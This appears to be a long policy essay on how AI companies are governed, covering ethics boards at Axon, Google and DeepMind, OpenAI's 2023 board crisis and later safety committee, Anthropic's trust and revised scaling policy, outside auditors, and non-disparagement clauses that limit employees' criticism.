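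DeepMind also had an internal committee. Schuett and colleagues say it oversaw the lab's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Insiders can evidently improve how a company releases a system, but it is much more doubtful that they could stop a contract their own bosses want.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices:

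1. Responsibilities. A board might advise the directors, review individual releases, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers.

2. Legal structure. The main choice is between an internal and an external board.

3. Membership. This covers who appoints members, who can remove them, how many there are and how much time they give.

4. Decision rules. These include the majority required, who can call a meeting, and whether the company has to obey.

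5. Resources. A board needs money, information and access to outside experts.

The scores below, from 0 to 2, are rough judgements of how much each choice would help a board find and stop a bad project that management wants. A question mark means too little information is public to give a score.

| | Axon's board, 2018–22 | Google's council, 2019 | DeepMind's board, promised in 2014 | Google's executive board, 2021 |
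|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | 2: AI policing products, from early development | 1: broad questions about AI | 1: reportedly only future general AI | 2: new projects and products |
| Legal structure | 1: outsiders, relying on Axon's promises | 0: outsiders, whom Google could dismiss at will | 2: reportedly a signed contract | 0: part of Google |
| Membership | 1: Axon chose first, then took suggestions | 0: Google chose everyone | ?: secret | 0: mostly senior executives |
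| Decision rules | 0: majority vote, advice only | 0: advice only | 2: reportedly sole control | ? |
| Resources | 1: good information, but two meetings a year | ?: four meetings planned | ? | 1: insiders' knowledge, no independent staff |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one bad choice can cancel several good ones. Axon's board had a wide remit and knew a lot about the drone project, but the chief executive could ignore it. DeepMind's board reportedly had more power than any of the others, but only over a technology that didn't exist yet, so it would have had no power over a contract to supply today's Gemini to an army.

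### A board that could answer the staff's demand

A board for DeepMind's staff could review every sale or custom project for armed forces, intelligence agencies and police, before Google signs and again whenever the use changes substantially. It would not need to review ordinary model releases. The board should be a separate entity with a contract for a fixed term of perhaps five years. That contract should be with Google, not just with DeepMind, so that it covers sales by Google Cloud.

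An ethics board at Google might have nine members. Google would appoint three, the staff would elect three, and those six would together choose the other three, including the chair. Google and the staff could each privately reject a few of the other's candidates before any names become public. This might have saved the 2019 council. Google should not be able to remove a member over a decision, a protection Schuett and colleagues also recommend.

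A compromise between pure advice and a full veto would let five members delay a contract for 30 days and six members block it, though Alphabet's directors could override a block. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors might need the same majority as the ethics board, which here would be two-thirds. The directors would also have to tell the staff whenever they overrode a block.

The board would also need its own staff, a right to see draft contracts, and permission to talk to engineers without a manager present. Google should pay for the board several years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, so that it can't cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. The Oversight Board's budget was $20 million a year. Axon gave the Policing Project $20,000 towards the cost of staffing Axon's board and preparing its first report. A board that reviews a few dozen contracts a year would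 need a budget between those two amounts.

### One classified contract

Suppose the Pentagon wants Google to install Gemini on a classified network, where analysts would use it to summarise drone footage and intelligence reports.

Google's sales team would have to refer the request to the board before bidding. It could send unclassified information, such as the general purpose and the draft terms. But the most important details, including which operations the analysts support, would be classified.

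In the United States, the government rather than the company decides who may see classified information. A person needs a clearance and an official reason to know the particular facts. Clearances normally go only to U.S. citizens, so the three members elected in London might all be ineligible. The Pentagon would also gain some control over who reviews its contract, because it could decline to clear a critic.

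The best available fix is probably a small panel of board members who obtain clearances in advance, including at least one elected by the staff, so the staff would need to elect at least one American. The panel would read the secret material and tell the other members only whether the planned use falls into a category the board has agreed to reject, such as selecting targets or mass surveillance. Sharing even that answer might require the government's approval.

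The other six would have to trust the panel on the secret facts, but they could examine the rest for themselves, including whether the terms prohibit any uses, whether Google can see what analysts ask Gemini to do once it runs on an isolated network, and whether Google can switch the model off. Axon's board raised much the same questions about police forces with armed drones.

Suppose the panel finds no sign of targeting, but Google would have no way to check how the analysts use the model later. Five members vote to delay the contract. Within the 30 days, Google negotiates the right to suspend the service and to have a cleared auditor inspect the records every three months. This satisfies two of the five, and the contract goes ahead with three members still opposed. The staff learn the result and any conditions that aren't secret. An engineer who still objects would need the individual right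 to refuse.

The Pentagon might also refuse to clear any board members. The board would then need a default rule, and the safest is to treat the contract as blocked unless the directors override the block. Without such a rule, classifying a contract would be an easy way to avoid the board's review, and the most sensitive contracts would get the least scrutiny. Google would still object that it could lose business through no fault of its own.

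A classified contract also prevents board members from using the tactic that worked at Axon, which was to resign and publicly explain why. The members who resigned there could do this because Smith had already made the school drone public. Members who resigned over a secret contract might be able to say little more than that they had resigned. A board that oversees classified work therefore needs formal power more than Axon's board did.

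### Objections to ethics boards

Axon's board spent more than a year on one product, which is far too slow for a company bidding for government work, but the product was a new kind of weapon and the board's members had other jobs. A board with full-time staff and a 30-day limit would be much faster, though its reviews would be shallower. Management could also use the deadline against the board. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may send information late or hide the important parts in long documents, so the 30 days should start only when the board has what it asked for. Rushing did not help Axon either, as it announced the school drone on a Thursday and paused it the following Monday.

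Critics also expect management to capture the board, since the company pays for it and supplies most of its information. The nine of Axon's twelve members who resigned were clearly not captured. It probably helped that they had careers elsewhere and gave up at most about $15,000 a year. Members of a busier board would have to be paid more, so resigning would cost them more. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. A single fixed term would help, because members would not need to please Google to be reappointed. It would not stop the members elected by staff from voting as the union wished.

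Outsiders will also know less about Gemini than the people who build it. Axon's board admitted that it had neither the time nor the expertise to vet every product. A board can hire specialists for technical questions, but many of the best work for competitors. Miles Brundage, for example, sat on Axon's board and was head of policy research at OpenAI by January 2023, and Google would be unlikely to show its contracts to someone from OpenAI. The harder question is often whether a military customer will keep to the terms of its contract, and former officers or human rights investigators may judge that better than engineers.

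Legitimacy is the hardest problem. In April 2018 about 40 civil rights groups told Axon's new board in a letter that its process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Several advocates whom Axon invited declined to join. The board later won over some sceptics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had signed the letter, but by 2022 its surveillance litigation director was on the board. A DeepMind board would find legitimacy much harder to gain, because the people most affected by a military contract may live in a war zone on another continent.

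Supporters of the armed forces can object from the other direction. Voters choose the government that sets defence policy, and nobody elected the board's nine members to obstruct it. The reply is that companies turn down customers all the time, and the board would only share in a choice that Google's executives now make by themselves. The board would not decide what the army may do. This reply holds as long as the government can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If Google were the only supplier, or every frontier lab had a similar board, a few private individuals could limit what an elected government can do. Axon's board did not claim that kind of authority. Its first report called for legislation on face recognition, on the grounds that companies can't be relied on to regulate themselves entirely.

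## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and safety oversight by company bodies

Unlike Axon's ethics board, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so we know far more about this case than about most boardroom disputes. The case is awkward for anyone who hopes that staff will make AI development safer, because OpenAI's staff used their leverage against the directors who were supposed to put safety ahead of profit.

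### The board's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over three deals, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that investors had no board seats and that directors had to represent the interests of "humanity" under the company's charter. The directors also decided whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Deciding that it had could have badly hurt Microsoft, whose early agreements gave it no rights to such technology.

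The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent: Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at a policy centre. Sutskever and the three independents could therefore outvote Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever, then chief scientist, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That majority came about only because several directors had left in quick succession, for various reasons. The board had the legal power to fire Altman all along, but whether it could use that power depended on who happened to be on it.

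### What the directors knew

Toner says the board struggled for years to get reliable information from Altman. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she recalls that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also says Altman several times gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody briefed the board, but it does not address the complaint about the safety processes.

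In the autumn of 2023, executives began sending the independent directors screenshots to support their complaints about Altman. At the directors' request, Sutskever assembled a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Toner gives a similar reason for telling almost nobody except the board's lawyers.

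The secrecy made it hard to check the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One allegation was about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department saw no need for an internal safety board to review the model. Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo named other people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever doesn't know whether anyone talked to them. He says he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

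Altman disputes this description of him and told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The directors may well have been right about him, but they hadn't done the work needed to prove it to a sceptical employee.

### Four days in November

The four directors voted unanimously to fire Altman. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a more specific explanation, according to GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'*. Most employees knew no more than Nadella did. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

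By the next day, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left. Microsoft estimated that hiring them and matching their pay and shares could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reports. Employees who threaten to resign normally risk their income, but Microsoft's offer to hire them all reduced that risk.

Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalls that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

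OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a coherent position for a director whose duty was to humanity, but a terrible way to win over employees. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

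The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November. Its signatories said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. He said in court that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

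On 21 November the board gave in. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus" by making the threat of a mass departure much more credible and strengthening Altman's bargaining position (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. That day Altman texted its executives to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Nadella acknowledged objecting to two other candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said the old board could have ignored him, and Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes Altman's remark on a podcast that the board could legally fire him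 but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

### Why the staff signed

On one reading, the staff corrected a bad decision, or at least a badly explained one. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever agrees that the process was rushed and blames the directors' inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

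The summary also says that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Even if so, the staff may still have overridden a safety check. Toner complained that she couldn't believe what Altman told her, including about safety processes, and a board in that position can't oversee safety even if every product so far has been harmless. David Schizer, a law professor whom Elon Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, made a similar point at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that he said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

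The second reading is that employees with a financial stake defeated directors who had none. Just after the reversal, Fortune (2023) wrote, "Looks like the money won". OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees of private companies have few other chances to sell their shares, and many at OpenAI expected to make a lot of money. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui says it was no surprise that the employees wanted Altman back, since "they all have an interest in the for-profit".

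Money surely mattered, but it can't be the only reason employees signed. Toner also mentions people who loved their teams, feared for their jobs, or had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid not to sign. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed because she thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse and its staff would move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever says he wasn't worried about losing his shares. If Microsoft really had matched everyone's equity, employees could have kept much of their wealth without saving OpenAI.

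The first reading explains more, though it is slightly too generous to the staff. They believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned, so even someone who shared the board's worries had a good reason to sign. Taylor's statement that over 95% of employees asked for Altman's return is therefore weak evidence that they trusted him. The staff also did not weigh and reject the board's case, because the board never showed it to them.

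Most of the witnesses have something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Musk's side used their testimony. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI, which has grown since he left, and he thinks the company is probably paying his lawyers. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so it did not settle whether the board should have fired Altman.

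The staff's victory is poor evidence of what employees could do in a dispute about safety. They wanted the same outcome as their chief executive and OpenAI's biggest investor, and that investor had promised them jobs. Both would probably oppose employees who tried to stop a release. Campbell's experience is discouraging too. She worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. OpenAI disbanded both of its long-term safety teams in 2024, and she left. Nobody can know whether the teams would have survived under another chief executive, or at Microsoft.

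### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee OpenAI created in May 2024 began as an advisory body under Altman, as Morris (2024) describes in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Altman left it that September, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's present terms date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation. The Foundation owns only 26% of the corporation, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

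- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security across the whole company.
- It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, leaving shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The committee's chair can attend meetings of the corporation's board but can't be a member of it.

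These commitments are stronger than the usual duties of a public benefit corporation, which the public can't enforce, because OpenAI made them to two state officials who supervise charities and could take it to court. The committee can also stop one model without firing anyone. In 2023 the directors' main power was to fire the chief executive, a step so drastic that it put the whole company at risk. A delay of a few weeks is much easier for staff and investors to accept.

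The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, appoints the committee. This is the weak point, since every member of that board except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, asked whether the nonprofit controls the business or the other way round. He was arguing his client's case, but the question is fair, because the directors who are supposed to restrain the company are mostly the same people who run it for shareholders.

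We also don't know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it quietly fixes problems or approves everything. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed without revealing secrets.

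### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. The trustees themselves own no shares in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. The trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

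The trustees can't block a model's release. If they think a release is reckless, they can raise it with the directors and eventually replace the ones they elected, but this is slow. As at OpenAI in 2023, the trust's strongest power is over people rather than decisions. The trust has publicly used its power to appoint directors, but there is no well-known case of those directors overruling management.

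Shareholders can also weaken the trust. According to Anthropic's published description, a large enough supermajority can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presents this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, but investors are most likely to think it has gone wrong when the trustees do something expensive. Anthropic's employees own shares too, so in a confrontation they might again have a financial reason to side with management.

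### Google's internal review

Google relies on committees of its own executives and staff. Under DeepMind's safety framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, the plan for it goes to internal bodies, which may include the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, leads the second. Management appoints these bodies and can overrule or dissolve them. Alphabet's board sits above them, and Google's two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes that elect it.

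On paper this is the weakest of the three arrangements, yet it has the clearest public record of refusals. In *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Reuters, 2021), Dave and Dastin reported that Google's cloud unit had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google had also blocked features that analyse emotions. Internal reviewers hear about projects early and can stop them before anyone has spent much money on them or become attached to them. But neither refusal seems to have gone against a senior executive who badly wanted the project.

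### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

A company can also restrain itself with a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing its models and for what it will do if one becomes dangerous. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, in which Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them.

Anthropic removed this pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company's main argument was that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced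 models.

This argument has considerable merit, since one lab's pause would do little to reduce the total danger if three others kept going. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. The company had hoped that its example would encourage other labs and governments to adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it could see that this hadn't worked well enough. If the promise had always depended on what others did, Anthropic should have written that condition into the first version. Without it, employees, customers and policymakers could rely on a pledge that the company then dropped when keeping it looked like a disadvantage.

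In exchange, Anthropic's new policy commits it to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models, which should help outsiders judge the company. But the change is probably a loss for employees. Under the old rule, an engineer who saw that the safeguards weren't ready could point to a specific promise the company was about to break. Now management can answer that the company's lead is too small to justify a pause, and an engineer usually can't prove otherwise.

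No outsider had to agree to the change. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's board approved amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto over them.

### Auditors, embedded evaluators and employees

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME, 2024). An Illinois law that also protects whistleblowers requires annual outside audits of frontier labs from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

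The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is a useful test of what each could add. The directors needed to know whether the model had gone through the safety review and what the legal department had said about it.

An auditor could probably answer the first question in an afternoon by comparing the list of released models with the review board's records. Few employees could do this for the whole company, since most see only their own team's work and asking for other teams' records might attract attention. An auditor also doesn't depend on the chief executive for promotion. But an annual audit could come many months after a release, when the company might already have replaced the model. And an auditor who checks a lab against its own rules has nothing to report if the lab has already relaxed the rule, as Anthropic did.

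An evaluator working inside the lab could raise the problem before the release. Evaluators could also catch mistakes that employees share, such as a whole team believing that a test is harder to cheat than it is. If one organisation had evaluators at several labs, it would notice when one lab tested much less than the others. However, the evaluators' access depends on voluntary pledges, and a lab could later narrow it or keep them out of important meetings. A contract would help protect that access. OpenAI has already given Microsoft the right to place 20 of its employees inside the company, which suggests that it can accommodate outsiders when it has a financial reason to.

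Neither would be likely to discover what Altman had said about the legal department's opinion. If he misreported it in a private conversation, only the people who heard him and those who knew what the lawyers had said could know. The same is true of the executives who told the board they no longer trusted him. Employees also notice pressure that leaves no record, such as a manager asking for a gentler summary of a bad test result. And they can object to a military contract that breaks no rule, which an auditor would mark as compliant.

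But employees can misunderstand what they see or, as Sutskever did, pass on what someone else told them. The most useful arrangement would let them speak privately to an auditor or evaluator, who could then check the documents. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had an insider's allegations and nobody independent to verify them. With an independent verifier, they could have dropped the wrong claims and shown the staff evidence for the rest.

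## Contracts that forbid criticism at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

An employee who wants to tell an auditor, a regulator or the public about a danger may first have to check their contract. A confidentiality clause forbids them to reveal the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and rests entirely on public information. OpenAI asked departing staff to accept both until 2024, and in autumn 2026 some Google DeepMind employees in London found that they had signed a ban on criticism with no end date. Courts might well refuse to enforce parts of such contracts, but few employees can afford a court case to find out which parts.

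### OpenAI's exit agreement

When Ilya Sutskever and other senior staff left OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, found an explanation in OpenAI's exit agreement. It forbade departing employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reported that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

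Vested equity is shares that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money in return for silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off. OpenAI, however, was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He refused to sign the contract forbidding criticism of the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. The contract barred colleagues who had signed from explaining their silence, but Kokotajlo could say publicly what he had given up and why.

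Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, since he may not have read every passage. The documents do show that the power to cancel shares was part of the rules for everyone's equity, not just a clause in one exit form.

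The documents also showed that OpenAI could exclude former employees from its tender offers, so they might never be able to sell their shares. This makes a promise never to confiscate those shares worth much less to them.

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees and released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It also dropped the ban from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo could keep his shares after all, but he had no way of knowing that when he refused.

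### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements with staff had broken the SEC's rules in several ways:

- The ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
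- Staff had to give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers whose information leads to large fines.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and to fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The SEC's rule forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities law violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that a contract silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the statement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing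 staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

If the whistleblowers described the agreements correctly, these precedents suggest that the complaint was serious. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over it. The rule covers only some AI safety concerns. It would help an employee who believes that the company misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who believes that the model is dangerous and that investors know it.

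### The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* published their letter on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.

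2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.

4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

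The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance won't overcome them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Because of broad confidentiality agreements, they could raise their concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them. Some also feared retaliation because it had happened to others in the industry.

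By then OpenAI had moved some way towards the first principle. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* mentions the company's reversal. The first principle is also the easiest for a company to accept, since criticism alone reveals no secrets.

The fourth would require much more, and it is vague about who decides that a process has failed. If the board examines an employee's concern and rejects it, the employee may sincerely believe that the process failed. The signatories do concede that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. A company could make this workable by agreeing in advance on a deadline after which employees may go public if the independent organisation has not given them a proper answer.

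### DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, who had just resigned from DeepMind over its military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google "for the duration of my life", but she criticised it anyway. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch had already raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September, and he says nothing changed.

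Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two current employees spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, which also read one of the contracts. It isn't clear how many people have signed a contract with the clause.

In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. Google did not say it would amend existing contracts, and it doesn't appear to have announced any such change since.

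New hires at Google can't criticise the company while they work there but can afterwards. Employees on the old contracts are still formally bound by a lifetime ban. People who have left have an executive's assurance, but no release like the one OpenAI sent its former employees.

Current staff want Google to delete the clause from the old contracts as well, NDTV reports. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to use a term is different from deleting it. A future executive may read the promise narrowly. An English court will sometimes hold a company to an assurance that someone has relied on, but the former employee would have to go to court to get that protection. Google could settle the matter by writing to everyone who signed and giving up the clause, which would need little negotiation because few people would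 object to being released from it.

By Kirsch's account, his formal disclosure in September achieved nothing, and Google made a promise only after nine days of publicity, which reflects poorly on its internal procedures. But Google hasn't said when it changed the terms for new hires, so his disclosure may have had some effect that he couldn't see.

### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

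British law voids a contract term only to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, so the rest of the term may survive. Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* notes that no court has tested the DeepMind clause and that not every critical statement about AI counts as a protected disclosure. An engineer could probably ignore the clause to reveal that managers hid evidence of a serious danger. Whistleblower law would probably not help her if she said it was wrong to sell Gemini to an army, because she would be objecting to a lawful contract. The clause is therefore most likely to be enforceable against the kind of criticism that Liguori and Kirsch wanted to make.

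Google would still have trouble enforcing the ban, because it would have to sue a former employee in public over remarks about military AI and show what harm they had done. One of the employees who spoke to the Post doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to Google, because companies often copy standard clauses without much thought, but a copied clause can intimidate people just as much.

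Even an employee with a strong legal case has a financial reason to sign. Suppose a lawyer had told Kokotajlo that there was a 90% chance a court would protect his $1.7 million. Refusing to sign would still have meant an expected loss of $170,000, plus legal fees and perhaps years of worry, while most of the benefit of his speaking out would have gone to other people. Few employees can afford such a loss, and the risk is harder to take for a junior engineer with debts or a visa to think about than for a senior one.

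There is good evidence that void clauses change behaviour, though it comes from non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020), which used a survey of about 11,500 Americans, found that workers with these clauses changed jobs less often, even in states whose courts won't enforce them. Many gave the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and workers who thought a lawsuit likely were more inclined to turn offers down. Employers don't hand out these clauses at random, so the clauses may not explain the whole difference. A ban on criticism could well deter people more, since someone who breaks a non-compete at least gets a new salary.

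In 2023 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with an overbroad ban on criticism. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this applies whether or not the employee signs or the company tries to enforce the ban. Another firm, Gunderson Dettmer, advises companies that they can still use such clauses if they define disparagement carefully and exempt employees' protected rights. The ruling may not last, because the board often reverses itself when its political majority changes. It also doesn't protect managers or workers in London.

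Some DeepMind staff, however, learned of their clause only after Liguori's interview, so it can't have kept them quiet before then. They may have said nothing because they were loyal, feared for their careers, or had no complaint. The clause makes it impossible for outsiders to tell which. If a lab forbids its former employees to criticise it, their silence isn't evidence that they were satisfied.

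### What companies have good reason to keep secret

AI labs have secrets worth protecting. A rival could save years of work by copying a training method, and a thief who obtained a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish. For example, an employee who described exactly how to make a model help with a biological weapon might cause the harm she was warning about.

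Confidentiality rules can also let a company share more with its own staff. In Fortune (2016), a Google spokesperson defended the company's rules by saying that its "open internal culture" meant frequently sharing launch plans and other confidential business information with employees. If employees passed everything on to journalists, managers would tell them less, and fewer people could notice a danger. Researchers might also stop writing frank messages about a model's faults if they expected the press to publish them.

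Defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging falsehoods, so the risk that insiders are wrong doesn't justify a ban on criticism. This holds even though a company that corrects them in public may have to reveal its own secrets or discuss a former employee's record.

These arguments support some restrictions much better than others:

| Restriction | Do the companies' reasons support it? |
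|---|---|
| Keeping code, model weights and training methods secret | Yes, for as long as they are still secret |
| Not publishing details that would help someone misuse a model | Yes, but staff should be able to tell a regulator |
| Not repeating colleagues' private messages | Mostly, unless the messages are evidence of wrongdoing |
| Not joining a competitor for a limited time | Partly, since some knowledge can't be left behind |
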